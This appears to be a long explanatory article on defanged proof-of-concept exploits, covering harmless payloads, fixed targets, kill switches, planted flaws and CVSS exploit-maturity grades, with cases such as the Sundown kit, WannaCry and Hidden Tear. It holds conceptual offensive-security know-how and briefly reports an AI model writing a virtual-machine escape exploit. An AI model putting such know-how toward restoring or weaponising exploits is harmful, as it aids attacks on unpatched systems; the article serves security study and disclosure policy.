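# Defanged proof-of-concept exploits: how code is made harmless and how easily that is undone

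## What a proof-of-concept exploit is and what defanging removes

A proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) is code or input made to show that a software flaw is real. Security researchers often publish PoCs with their reports, and many first "defang" them by removing, limiting or disabling the part that would do damage. This practice assumes that an author can demonstrate a flaw without giving readers a working attack. Whether that works depends on what the author removed and how hard it is for a reader to put it back.

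A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to cause an effect, such as running commands on another person's machine. The payload is the part of an exploit that runs after it gains control, and it determines what happens to the victim.

### From flaw to attack

In an invented example, a museum has a program that prints badges. Visitors type their names on a web page, and the program copies each name into a slot in memory with room for 64 characters. The programmer forgot to make the program check the name's length. Directly after the slot, the computer stores a record of where in the program to continue after copying the name. A name longer than 64 characters runs past the end of the slot and overwrites this record.

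Triggering this flaw takes almost no skill. Someone enters a name of several hundred characters, which overwrites the note of where the program should resume with nonsense. The program then tries to continue from a place that does not exist and crashes. The museum loses only the use of its badge printer for the morning.

Gaining control takes more work. The attacker has to find out which characters of the long name overwrite the note, and replace those characters with the address of instructions the attacker wants to run. The program then continues from that address instead of crashing.

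Modern operating systems have defences against exactly this. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves the contents of memory around, so that the attacker does not know which address to write. Data execution prevention stops the computer from running, as instructions, anything that arrived as data, such as a name. Getting past these defences can be harder than everything before it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) classes the evasion of ASLR as exploit engineering, and rates it as significantly more complex than repeating an attack until the timing happens to come right. (FIRST is a US non-profit that helps computer security response teams. Its scoring system, CVSS, is a widely used standard for rating the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.)

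The payload matters only after that. It might open the calculator program on the museum's computer, copy the visitor list or encrypt every file on the network. Getting in takes largely the same work in all three cases.

The last problem is reliability. The theatre across the road runs an older version of the badge program, in which the note lies a few characters further along, so the same exploit may fail there. An exploit that works one time in ten crashes the printer the other nine times, and somebody will investigate. A weaponized exploit is reliable and complete enough to use against real targets, so its author has to solve this problem too.

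Turning a public flaw into a working attack can take a lot of work. In July 2024 the security company Qualys announced CVE-2024-6387, a flaw in OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) The flaw allowed an attacker without a password to run commands on the server. Vlad O and Daniel C (2024) write in *The Wild West of Proof of Concept Exploit Code (PoC)* that the attacker had to know the target system closely, because the memory layout and the core C library differ between Linux distributions. The attack also depended on timing, and even a five-hour attempt was about as conspicuous as brute-force password guessing. They judged that this complexity deterred attackers "to some degree".

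Many flaws take far fewer steps to exploit. A worked example in FIRST's user guide describes a web server that discloses the administrator's password in reply to one simple request. Triggering such a flaw already does the harm, so an author who wants to demonstrate it has little to remove except the request itself.

### Where each kind of defanging cuts

Authors have several ways to make a PoC harmless, and each interrupts the path from flaw to attack at a different place.

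| What the author does | Where it cuts | What a reader would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at a crash (a trigger-only PoC) | Right after triggering the flaw | Control, a way past the defences, a payload and reliability |
| Withholds a step | Usually at gaining control or getting past the defences | The missing step |
| Plants a deliberate error | Anywhere in the code | The diagnosis and the correction |
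| Uses a harmless payload | At the payload | A different payload |
| Ties the code to one version or one test machine | At reliability across targets | The details of other targets |
| Builds in a kill switch, a condition that stops the code from running or spreading | Before the payload runs, or before the code spreads | The removal of the condition |

Delayed release, another common precaution, leaves the code intact. The author waits until users have had time to install a patch, so that fewer systems are still vulnerable when the exploit is published.

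How much defanging removes varies a great deal. A PoC that only triggers the bug leaves nearly all the difficult work undone. An exploit with a harmless payload leaves almost none, because its author has already worked out how to gain control, get past the defences and perhaps make the exploit reliable. A public archive might label both "PoC".

### Who uses PoCs and what they need

Authors cannot simply cut as early as possible, because other people need the code to do something.

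- Vendors need to reproduce the fault and find its cause. A crash that happens every time is often enough, although a vendor who doubts the severity may want to see control.
- Defenders who test patches run the PoC before and after the update. They need a clear result and no damage to the machine, which may be one that the organisation depends on.
- Detection writers make the rules that pick attacks out of network traffic and system logs. They need code that behaves as a real attack would, and a crash gives them little to go on for the later stages.
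- Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their own systems, need control, a working payload and reasonable reliability.
- Attackers need the same things as penetration testers, and many of them also need the code to work on a large number of systems with little attention.

Removing parts of a PoC also weakens it as proof. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* includes a metric that rates confidence in a vulnerability report. A functional exploit can support the top grade, "Confirmed". A PoC that verifies at least one impact can support the next grade down, "Reasonable". FIRST's example of that grade is a write-up whose explanation the researcher has obscured or "left as an exercise to the reader". The bottom grade covers reports such as an intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce, with signs of memory corruption but an uncertain impact.

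Rules about PoCs are hard to write because the needs of testers and attackers overlap, and a program does the same thing to a target whether or not the person running it has permission. GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, removed a PoC for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server that attackers were already exploiting. It then proposed to ban exploits that support ongoing attacks while still welcoming code for security research. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates* reports the objections. Jason Lang, a consultant at the security firm TrustedSec, argued that one person might apply the ban to a single PoC and another to the whole of Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made exploits that testers use every day. Robert Graham of Errata Security pointed out that attackers had already automated the download of his code, so he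 would technically be in breach.

### What defanging may guard against

People who defend the practice may have any of three dangers in mind, and they call for very different amounts of protection.

The simplest case is an accident, in which a tester runs the code on the wrong machine, or on the right machine without having read it. This seems to happen often. Vlad O and Daniel C cite HoneyPoC, a project in which the researcher Andy Gill released PoCs as bait. Its preliminary finding was that people will run anything blindly. They also analyzed a supposed exploit that appeared within days of the OpenSSH flaw's announcement. It came with a list of 2.6 million internet addresses and a script to aim the program at each of them, but the program installed a backdoor on the computer of whoever ran it. A comment in one source file called the payload there a placeholder, which was no evidence of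 safety because the harmful code was in a different file. An honest author can prevent most accidents with simple measures, such as a harmless payload or a fixed target, because nobody is trying to get around them.

Unskilled misuse means that someone who could not write an exploit runs one that somebody else wrote. According to FIRST, public exploit code makes a flaw more severe because easy-to-use code adds unskilled people to the potential attackers. An obstacle meant to stop them has to be more than a line that anyone can spot and delete, but it need not stop an expert. Even a small obstacle may matter where attackers fetch code automatically, as in Graham's case, because a defanged PoC downloaded by a script stays defanged until a person changes it.

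Misuse by skilled attackers is the hardest to prevent, because they can read the code, see what is missing and write it. They might also have built the exploit from the patch alone. This limits what any obstacle can achieve, because an attacker will start afresh if restoring the missing part is more work. Compared with no publication at all, a defanged PoC will usually save a skilled attacker some work, if only by showing where the flaw is and that it is real. The PoC's author has to hope that the saving is small or that defenders gain more.

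Defanged PoCs can be compared by their restoration cost, which is the skill, time and money someone needs to turn one into a weaponized exploit. In the museum case, a competent programmer might replace a harmless payload in an hour. The same person might need weeks to get from the crash to a working exploit, or might find it impossible on a system with good defences. These times are illustrative, and real ones vary with the flaw.

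The effort needed to restore a defanged exploit depends on who is doing it. An obstacle that stops a beginner for good may delay an expert by only ten minutes. If the person who restores the exploit then shares it, everyone else can simply download it. For a popular flaw, a defanging method should therefore be judged by how much it hinders the most capable person willing to publish, rather than the average attacker. An obstacle that is eventually overcome can still protect people, because many proof-of-concept exploits concern an N-day, a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch, but still unfixed on many systems. Each week of delay leaves fewer of those systems vulnerable. AI models that write exploit code could reduce the effort by supplying skill that the user lacks.

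### How CVSS grades the maturity of an exploit

CVSS is the closest thing to an official measure of how far public code is from a working attack. Its base score describes the flaw itself, and another metric reflects the exploits that exist for it.

In version 3.1 this metric is called "Exploit Code Maturity", and FIRST defines four grades. "Unproven" means that no exploit code is available or that an exploit is theoretical. "Proof-of-Concept" covers code that does not work in all situations and "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker". "Functional" code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. "High" is for code that works in every situation or spreads by itself, and for flaws that need no exploit code because anyone can follow widely available instructions by hand. The grade enters the score as a multiplier, as NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* set out (NVD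 is the US government's National Vulnerability Database):

Temporal score = round up (base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence)

The line between "Proof-of-Concept" and "Functional" is a rough measure of how much work it takes to restore a defanged exploit. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, collects the metric's successive wordings on a page called *Exploit Maturity*, and the earliest already includes the phrase "substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker". The measure does not follow defanging closely, because the grades describe how well an exploit works, regardless of what its payload does. A museum exploit that reliably opens the calculator on most installations would count as "Functional" even though its payload is harmless.

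Version 4.0, which NVD dates to November 1, 2023, has three grades. In FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, "Attacked" applies if someone has reported attacks, successful or not, or if public or private tools, such as exploit toolkits, make exploitation simpler. "Proof-of-Concept" applies if exploit code is public and the analyst knows of no such attacks or tools. "Unreported" applies if the analyst knows of none of these. FIRST removed the phrase about modification by a skilled attacker, dropped "Code" from the metric's name, and added a mention of exploitation instructions alongside code.

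Jogi (2023), in *CVSSv4 Public Preview Announcement*, a blog post for Qualys, described the change as a merger of "High" and "Functional" into "Attacked". The final wording does not quite support that for code that works well but that nobody has yet used:

| Situation | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No public code and no known attacks | Unproven | Unreported |
| Public code that needs substantial work | Proof-of-Concept | Proof-of-Concept |
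| Public code that works in most situations, with no known attacks or toolkits | Functional | Proof-of-Concept on the wording; Attacked according to Jogi |
| Reliable, easy-to-use automated tools | High | Attacked |

An analyst could argue that any working script "simplifies" exploitation and therefore belongs under "Attacked". The specification gives toolkits as its example and leaves unclear whether a working script also counts.

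FIRST gives only brief reasons for the changes. Its landing page for the new version, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, lists the threat metrics as "simplified and clarified" and exploit maturity as having "clearer values". The user guide adds that FIRST wanted threat information to affect the score more, in response to complaints that many base scores were too high. Neither list of changes gives a separate reason for dropping the distinction between PoC and functional code. A practical argument for dropping it is that an analyst can look up reports of attacks more easily than judge how much work a piece of code still needs. But without the distinction, a "Proof-of-Concept" grade in version 4.0 may stand for a bare crash or for an exploit that lacks only a harmful payload.

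According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a score without threat information assumes by default that an attacker has a functional exploit, although only three to five percent of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits. An analyst who finds that only a PoC exists may lower the score. A flaw with a public PoC and no known attacks can therefore score lower than an otherwise identical flaw whose exploit status nobody has checked.

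## Harmless payloads and the calculator

Many researchers defang an exploit by letting it run to the end but making it do something harmless there. On Windows, it usually opens the calculator. For example, someone visits a malicious web page, the calculator appears, and nothing else happens. Radical Notion's *What is a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit?*, an explainer last reviewed in June 2026, calls opening the calculator the classic PoC for a flaw that lets an attacker run code.

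The calculator suits demonstrations because it comes with Windows, so the researcher has nothing to install, and everyone in the room can see it open. It changes no files, and closing the window ends the demonstration. It is also good evidence, because a browser does not start a calculator on its own. If one appears, the author of the web page must have made the computer run it, and could have made it run any other program that the same user may run. Researchers call this arbitrary code execution.

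### Where the custom came from

The origin of the custom is obscure, but the idea of a harmless command predates the earliest dated calculator example below. In *Proof of Concept*, Jericho (2006) complained that people had begun to use the term for almost anything. According to Jericho, it originally meant working code that at least caused a crash or a denial of service, or ran an arbitrary command, "even harmless", with no particular program specified.

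Researchers give such demonstrations in front of an audience at contests like Pwn2Own, held at the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver, where they win prizes by breaking into fully updated computers. In 2010, Charlie Miller took over a MacBook through its Safari browser and got a command shell, a window in which an attacker can type instructions to the machine, Threatpost reported. A year later, the French company VUPEN attacked the same browser and opened the calculator. MacRumors' *Researchers Exploit Safari Security Hole in Five Seconds at PWN2OWN* (2011) reports that the attack took five seconds from first contact and won $15,000 and a new laptop. According to eWeek, the team had to launch the calculator and write a file to the disk to prove that the exploit had gained the user's full access. The file added evidence because a calculator window shows only that the attacker can start a program.

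By 2012 the custom of launching the calculator was familiar enough to joke about. *Why Isn't my PoC Launching calc.exe?* (Stevens, 2012) offered readers a small program that closes the Windows calculator whenever anything other than the normal desktop starts it, so that they could "mess with all those PoCs".

Defenders also wrote detection rules for the calculator. *Suspicious Calculator Usage* (Roth, 2019) is one such rule, written in Sigma, a shared format for describing suspicious events in system logs. It raises a high-level alert when the calculator starts with extra instructions on its command line, or when a program of that name runs from outside the usual Windows folders. Roth gives two likely causes, a PoC or an attempt to evade detection. An ordinary launch from the usual folder does not trigger the rule. The rule can help a defender notice someone trying out an exploit, but it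 misses an attacker who has replaced the payload, because the calculator never starts. Detecting that attacker requires rules for the earlier steps of the attack.

Other harmless payloads serve the same purpose, such as opening Notepad, the plain text editor in Windows. For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write PoCs. One of them had built pauses into an attack on a website's database so that the test would not crash the system.

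### A part made to be swapped

A harmless payload is the weakest of the common limits because the payload is a separate part of the exploit. As the museum example showed, getting in takes much the same work whatever the payload does. Exploit authors also have good reason to keep the payload separate, since testers can then try several payloads with one exploit or reuse a favourite payload in different exploits.

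Swapping the calculator for a harmful payload sometimes takes extra work. Some exploits leave room for only a small payload, and a computer's other defences may block a harmful program where they would let a calculator open. But an attacker who faces these problems already controls the program. VUPEN's three researchers spent about two weeks finding their flaw and writing the exploit, which had to get past both ASLR and data execution prevention. Making it open the calculator can have taken only a small fraction of that time.

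Criminals also profit from separating the exploit from the payload. An exploit kit is a set of ready-made exploits on a web server that attacks the browsers of visitors, who often arrive through a hacked site or a malicious advertisement. Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* describes how customers pay for each installation of their malware. They need less and less programming experience because they only have to provide the payload. These customers therefore supply the part that a PoC that opens the calculator lacks, a malicious payload.

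### Theori's Edge exploit and the Sundown kit

In January 2017 criminals began using a PoC of this kind within days. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, the Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, had privately reported two flaws in the part of Microsoft's Edge browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Microsoft patched them on November 8, 2016. On January 4, 2017 Theori, a security start-up in Austin, Texas, announced an exploit that used both. Two days later a French researcher known as Kafeine reported that the Sundown exploit kit was using it, according to SecurityWeek's *Edge Exploits Added to Sundown EK*. Qualys gives the interval as around 24 hours.

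Theori had released two versions. According to its notes, reproduced in Vulners' *Microsoft Edge (Windows 10)*, one opens Notepad and the other stops at a breakpoint, an instruction that pauses a program for inspection. Both do so only after gaining control of the browser. Kafeine found that Sundown most likely delivered ZLoader, a program that brings in other malware, according to a Threatpost article copied by Vulners.

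Two first-hand analyses show how little the authors of such kits had to change:

- Biasini, Brumaghin and Chiu, of Cisco's research group Talos, took apart Sundown's copy of a PoC for an older flaw in Internet Explorer. The biggest difference was at the end, where the original opened Notepad and Sundown's copy fetched and ran malware. Theori had published a PoC for that flaw too, in 2016, and Kafeine said that it found its way into four kits.
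- nao_sec's *Analyzing KaiXin Exploit Kit* (2017) examined a different kit, which mainly targeted China, some ten months after Theori's release. Apart from deleted comments, its attack on Edge almost matched the version of Theori's code that stops at a breakpoint. The payload came separately, and somebody else had already published that part as well.

Exploit kit operators had plenty of malware to deliver, but the timing suggests they had nobody to write an Edge exploit. Microsoft's patch was public for eight weeks before Theori's release, and a skilled person can often work out a flaw by comparing the old software with the new. Yet Microsoft says it saw no exploit kit attack Edge at any point in 2016. Kafeine offered two guesses about why kits had added nothing new for six months: either such exploits had become harder to write, or the people who supplied them to Angler, a leading kit that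 disappeared in 2016, had left the business. This is a single case, and someone might have built an Edge exploit that January without Theori's help.

How much damage followed is less certain. Kafeine expected other kits to copy the exploit within hours or days, but he had not seen it in any of them by the next Monday. Malwarebytes' March 2017 review, *Exploit kits*, however, lists both Edge flaws among those that kits used most. In 2018, in posts collected on GitHub, Kafeine wrote that an exploit for Adobe's Flash Player was, as far as he knew, the first new working exploit in untargeted kits since July 2016. His statement leaves out the Edge exploit, perhaps because it seldom worked against real visitors.

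Both accounts can be right, because a kit may use an exploit often without much success. Biasini and colleagues found that Sundown tried every exploit it had on each visitor, whereas most kits tried only one, so its operators lost little by including an unreliable one. Replacing the payload gave them an attack within two days but did not make it reliable.

### What a crash leaves undone

A trigger-only PoC leaves out far more than one with a harmless payload, although the two can look alike. The breakpoint version of Theori's exploit also stops the browser, and an onlooker might mistake this for a simple crash, but it stops at the point where an attacker's own instructions would begin. In a trigger-only PoC, the program fails because something in its memory is wrong, and nobody has yet shown that an attacker can control what happens next. An expert may spend weeks trying to gain that control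 and fail, because many crashes give an attacker no influence over the program at all.

Even the cause of a crash can be hard to establish. Loeb (2017) describes a PoC by Laurent Gaffié for a flaw in the Windows service that enforces security policy. The PoC could make a computer unresponsive, and Microsoft released a patch in November 2016. Nicolas Economou of Core Security then noticed that the PoC did not behave as intended on Windows 10 and found that Gaffié had misread the fault. The service had tried to allocate a huge block of memory, failed, and then tried to use a null pointer. His analysis led Microsoft to issue another bulletin and patch. An attacker usually can't do more with this type of crash, because the program is trying to access data at an address where there is none.

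The Edge flaws show both stages. Qualys' *Chakra* describes the first as a PoC of the vulnerability, which came after Project Zero's discovery. Theori did the further work needed to open a program on the user's screen, and published the result. If Theori had stopped at a crash, Sundown's developers would have had to do that work themselves or pay someone else to do it.

Human experts no longer have to do all of this work. The security company Calif reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a way out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) after a handful of prompts and wrote an exploit of about 1,500 lines that opens the calculator.

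### An empty payload that spread anyway

A harmless payload does not make the rest of a program harmless. The Concept virus, which appeared in August 1995, consisted of macros, small programs that Microsoft Word can store inside a document. According to F-Secure, when someone opened an infected document, the virus copied its macros into Word's global template, and from then on it infected every document the user created with the "Save As" command. One macro, named "PayLoad", contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point", and the virus never ran it.

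Nobody has confirmed who wrote Concept. The Independent's *Following the wrong script* reports industry rumours that a Microsoft contractor wrote it and that it was accidentally released on a CD-ROM the company sent out. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* also reports that the virus was on Microsoft CDs.

The virus was mild by the usual standard for payloads. Trend Micro calls it basically harmless, and Indiana University's *In Microsoft Word, what is the Prank macro or Concept virus?* told users it was an annoyance that caused no data loss. But F-Secure records that it was extremely widespread from 1995 to 1997. People had to find and remove it, and The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that it made documents difficult to save. Its author had included code to spread the virus without any code to do damage, but had no way to recall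 it.

The two Concept variants that F-Secure lists, Concept.F and Concept.G, only display a box with different text, so its description does not support the idea that later virus writers simply filled in the empty macro. The first Excel macro virus, Laroux, had no malicious payload either, according to Trend Micro, whose history of macro malware extends from these harmless early viruses to targeted attacks. The attackers probably drew more on Concept's idea than on its code, since Concept had shown that an ordinary document could carry a virus from one computer to another.

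### What the custom protects against

The best argument for the calculator is that it limits accidents of the kind the HoneyPoC project pointed to. If someone runs the exploit against the wrong server, opening a calculator there does little harm. But the calculator makes only the last step of the exploit safe. An exploit that fails before it reaches its payload can still crash the program it attacks, which is a nuisance on a test machine and may be serious in a hospital.

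Opening the calculator also gives better proof than a crash, which a vendor can more easily dismiss as a minor bug. Some authors set stricter standards. Of the developers whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed, one accepted only automated code that anyone can run with the same result, and another's ideal was a program that takes complete control of a system once the user types in its address. An author with these standards who still wants to publish something harmless can disarm little except the payload.

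The third defence is that a calculator signals the author's intent, because the author chose a demonstration when a harmful payload would have been just as easy. But a dishonest author can easily give the same signal, as the fake OpenSSH exploit with its "placeholder" payload shows. Defenders also learn little about the danger from a calculator. In December 2025 a researcher released a PoC for a severe flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. HEAL Security's *PoC Exploit Released for Critical React, Next.js RCE Vulnerability (CVE-2025-55182)* reported that it opened a Linux calculator on the target server. Rapid7 tested a PoC by the same researcher and, in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), called it a "working weaponized" exploit, which was the more useful description for a company with unpatched servers.

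The React case cannot show how much a published calculator exploit helps attackers. The next morning the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those under attack, but OX Security's *React2Shell* notes reports of exploitation within hours of its disclosure. Attackers also had many PoCs to start from. Trend Micro later counted nearly 145 public ones of varying quality, some with automated mass scanning.

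Developers disagree about how much responsibility remains with an exploit's author. One developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone depending on who holds it. Another had helped build a full exploit that got into the wrong hands. Several organisations suffered as a result, and he distanced himself afterwards.

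## Fixed targets, kill switches and planted flaws

A harmless payload doesn't restrict where the rest of an exploit can run. Some authors instead restrict the rest of the exploit by writing it for one particular target, building in a condition that stops it, or planting a weakness that they can later use against anyone who misuses it. Anyone who has the source code can edit any check in it. Deleting a condition may take a minute and remove the restriction entirely, but if an exploit contains numbers that fit only one machine, deleting them breaks it, and somebody has to work out the right numbers for the next machine.

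### An exploit for one virtual machine

In 2019 the security company Capsule8 published an exploit that worked on only one release of one virtual machine. That January, Qualys had announced three flaws in systemd-journald, which collects and stores logs on many Linux systems. Anyone with an ordinary account on such a system, or any malware running there, could use the flaws to gain administrator powers. The Register's *The D in SystemD stands for Danger, Will Robinson!* called Capsule8's code "defanged" and told readers not to panic.

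The exploit assumed that ASLR was off, which is rarely true of a machine in real use. It also needed particular results from the hash function that systemd-journald uses to turn log entries into numbers. Capsule8 had done the calculation in advance for only one release of an Ubuntu image for Vagrant, a tool that gives every developer an identical virtual machine.

Getting past either limit takes more than deleting a line. Attacking a different Linux distribution requires redoing the calculation, which The Register reports existing tools can do. Attacking a normal server also requires an ASLR bypass, which Capsule8 was still hesitating to publish. An unskilled user probably couldn't do either, and the script would most likely fail if someone ran it on a normal server by mistake.

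The fixed target also limits what defenders can do with the exploit. Capsule8 wrote it to verify that its own product detected such attacks, and an identical virtual machine works well for that. But the company also offered the code for testing whether computers were at risk, and it is much less useful for that purpose. If the exploit fails on an administrator's server, the server may be safe, or it may just differ from Capsule8's image.

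On May 10, 2019 Qualys released its own exploit. According to Qualys' *System Down* (2019), it covered two of the three flaws and worked on vulnerable versions of Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and CentOS, and adding other systems should be "relatively easy". Attackers who wanted to reach several kinds of Linux then had little reason to repair Capsule8's version. Its limits had helped for less than four months, although administrators could install the patches in that time.

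### BlueKeep and targeting by hand

Metasploit's exploit for BlueKeep left the user to supply the details of the target. BlueKeep, or CVE-2019-0708, is a flaw in the Windows service that lets people operate a computer remotely. Just over a million vulnerable machines were still exposed on the internet when Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) announced the exploit on September 6 of that year. (Rapid7 develops Metasploit together with volunteers.)

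By default, the module only identifies the version of Windows and reports whether the machine is probably vulnerable. To exploit the machine, the user has to enter details of the target by hand. The exploit depends on how Windows arranges the memory of its kernel, the core of the operating system, which varies with the version and with whether the machine is physical or virtual. If the details are wrong, the target crashes with a blue screen. On servers, the exploit also worked only if an administrator had changed one setting from its default.

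Rapid7 did not present any of this as a safeguard. It wrote that it might lift the restriction on servers later, and it released the code partly to get volunteers' help with automatic targeting, reliability and a wider range of targets. It published the code because, in its view, defenders need access to the same capabilities as attackers, particularly defenders who rely on open-source tools. Rapid7's *CVE-2019-0708 BlueKeep RCE*, the module's reference page, still leaves the matching to the user.

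Targeting by hand hinders anyone who wants to attack thousands of machines unattended, because a script that guesses will crash many of them instead of taking them over. It is less of an obstacle to someone patient enough to study one target. The BlueKeep module already contains a way to gain control, so that attacker mostly needs information about the victim's computer. This makes the module easier to get working than Capsule8's exploit, which was missing a technique, but harder than code in which the target is only a setting.

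The module's default behaviour prevents an accidental attack, but a careless user can still crash the target. Rapid7 warned that a security product will probably also crash an unpatched machine if it cuts the connection halfway through an attack.

### A target that is only a setting

The museum's exploit might be written to contact only the address of the author's test machine. A reader can turn it into a working attack by changing that address, without knowing anything about memory or ASLR.

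In August 2015, the Turkish programmer Utku Sen published the source code of Hidden Tear, a demonstration of ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Hidden Tear is not an exploit, because it uses no vulnerability, but Sen limited it in the same ways. It encrypted only the files in a folder called "test" on the user's desktop, and did nothing if that folder did not exist.

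The restriction protected students who ran the program on their own computers, but it did not delay criminals for long. Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, found that one of the first criminal versions had removed the restriction and encrypted files across the whole desktop. In the summer of 2016, Antazo, Gelera and colleagues, in *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear, EDA2*, described a program called FSociety that still looked for a "test" folder and encrypted nothing without one. They took this as a sign that it was unfinished.

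### Metasploit's defanged mode

Metasploit has a setting that its developers called "defanged". In November 2006 a user wrote to the project's mailing list that the web interface showed the server in "Defanged" mode, with the options to check and exploit a target unavailable. H D Moore, who founded Metasploit, replied in *Regarding the 'Defanged mode' problem* (2006) that the mode is off unless someone switches it on when starting the program. The project did so on its public demonstration server because "we dont want to run exploits for random people off the internet". He told the user to run his own copy.

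The option also appeared in Metasploit's command-line console. A copy of the console's manual page at git.danix.xyz describes the option only as "Execute the console as defanged".

The program checks only whether the person who started it turned the mode on, so the mode restricts visitors to someone else's server but not people with their own copy of Metasploit. This was enough for the demonstration server, because visitors could not edit the code running on it. However, Tenable's *CVE-2005-2482* (2005) records a flaw in how version 2.4 and earlier applied the check, which let users bypass it.

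### The WannaCry kill switch

The most famous kill switch was in the WannaCry ransomware, not a PoC, and the malware's developers may not have meant it to be a kill switch. WannaCry, which spread by itself between Windows computers, broke out on May 12, 2017 and hit hospital systems across Britain within hours.

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who writes as MalwareTech, ran a sample that day and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered internet domain. He registered it. This was routine, as MalwareTech (2017) explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because infected computers then contact a server that researchers control, which lets the researchers count them. He did not yet know what this domain did, and he briefly believed he had made things worse, because an employee told him that registering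 it had set off the encryption. He ran the sample again, and nothing happened. Then he made the domain unreachable from his test computer and reran the sample, which encrypted his files.

The program tried to connect to the domain and continued only if the connection failed. Once the domain was live, new copies that could reach it exited without encrypting files or spreading.

The attackers' reason for including the check is uncertain. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions several theories, including that it really was a kill switch. MalwareTech thought it was a botched attempt to hide from researchers. Some of the isolated systems researchers use to study malware answer every domain request, even for domains that do not exist. Malware can therefore request an unregistered domain and exit if it gets an answer, which suggests that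 it is being studied. The Necurs malware requests five random domains and compares the answers. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so registering that domain made every copy behave as if it were being studied.

As a safety measure, the check was seriously weak because WannaCry ran whenever it received no answer. Computers that could not reach the domain were unprotected, and the researchers had to keep their server available while traffic brought it close to its maximum load. A kill switch would be safer if the code ran only while it received permission, although someone could still delete that condition.

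MalwareTech warned the next day that the domain stopped only this sample and that the attackers could remove the check. Altered copies appeared on May 14, and *WannaCry new variants detected* (msuiche, 2017) describes two of them. One contacted a different domain. msuiche registered that domain too and reported that this kept about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the infection. The other copy spread without a working switch but encrypted nothing, because the part that held the ransomware was corrupt.

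Whoever made these copies apparently did not have the source code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#WannaCry Roars Back After Killing the Kill Switch*, Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint said that they looked like altered copies of the finished program, not new versions built by the original authors. Editing a finished program is clumsier than changing its source code. According to SearchSecurity, Hutchins argued that the people who removed the switch had damaged the program in the process and so disabled the ransomware.

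The broken copies were still circulating two years later, when Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* counted more than 12,000 variants. Sophos called the bypass of the kill switch their most consequential modification. It saw the original only 40 times, few enough that researchers' tests might account for all of them. According to Computer Weekly, Sophos analysed more than 2,700 samples, all of which got past the switch and none of which could encrypt anything. A Sophos researcher told SearchSecurity that the risk from them was limited to nuisance and wasted bandwidth. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that somebody could technically restore WannaCry's full effect by repairing the fault.

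WannaCry's switch stopped the first outbreak, but editing defeated it within two days. After that, an accident in the editing protected people. An author who publishes a PoC as source code cannot expect the same luck, because a reader can remove a check cleanly and rebuild the program.

### Hidden Tear's planted flaw

Besides using the "test" folder, Sen planted a flaw in Hidden Tear's encryption. A planted flaw does not prevent an attack, but it gives the author and anyone else who knows about it a way to repair the damage afterwards.

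Ransomware usually makes a secret key, encrypts the victim's files with it, sends the key to the attacker and erases it from the computer. Without the key, nobody can restore the files. Sen made Hidden Tear's key predictable, so an expert could work it out from traces on the computer, including the time stamp on an encrypted file.

He gave two reasons in November 2015. According to SecurityWeek's *Educational Ransomware Abused by Cybercriminals*, he wanted to show beginners and students how ransomware works, and he had designed a "honeypot for script kiddies", or bait for unskilled attackers. *Hidden Tear Ransomware Still Wreaking Havoc* (2017), a post on a data-recovery company's blog, explains the second reason more fully. Unskilled criminals were already buying ransomware as a service. If a free product drew them away, their victims would at least face encryption that somebody could undo,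 and the sellers would lose business.

Criminals did take the code, and at first the planted flaw worked:

- Linux.Encoder, which appeared in November 2015, was the first ransomware aimed at Linux. Its makers released three versions, and SecurityWeek's *Encryption Flaw Used to Crack Cryptear Ransomware* reports that the security company Bitdefender broke the encryption of all three.
- Cryptear.B came from a hacked website in Paraguay in January 2016, disguised as an installer for Adobe's Flash Player. It demanded 2,000 Brazilian reals, about $500. Its maker had started from an edition of Hidden Tear for computers without an internet connection, which should have saved the key to a USB drive. Instead the program left the key in a text file and then encrypted that file along with the rest. Paying the ransom was therefore unlikely to help. Sen obtained a sample and said that he had broken it.
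- Securelist found 24 further samples. Their makers had left Sen's flaw in place, so victims could recover their files with some computation.

Several of the 24 samples did not store the key anywhere, and others sent it to example.com, an address that does not work for collecting keys. Tripwire, in an overview of the affair, concluded that victims of the example.com samples had lost their data for good. Securelist, which had analysed the samples, made no such exception. Its account makes more sense, because Sen's flaw allowed an expert to calculate the key without the attacker's copy, as with Cryptear.B.

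Recovery had practical limits. In *Decrypting HiddenTear Ransomware for free with HT Brute Forcer*, Paganini describes a free tool that searches for the key using one small file, then asks the user whether that file opened correctly. A decryptor described by Bournemouth University fails if the victim has restarted the computer since the attack, which many people would do first.

### EDA2 and Magic

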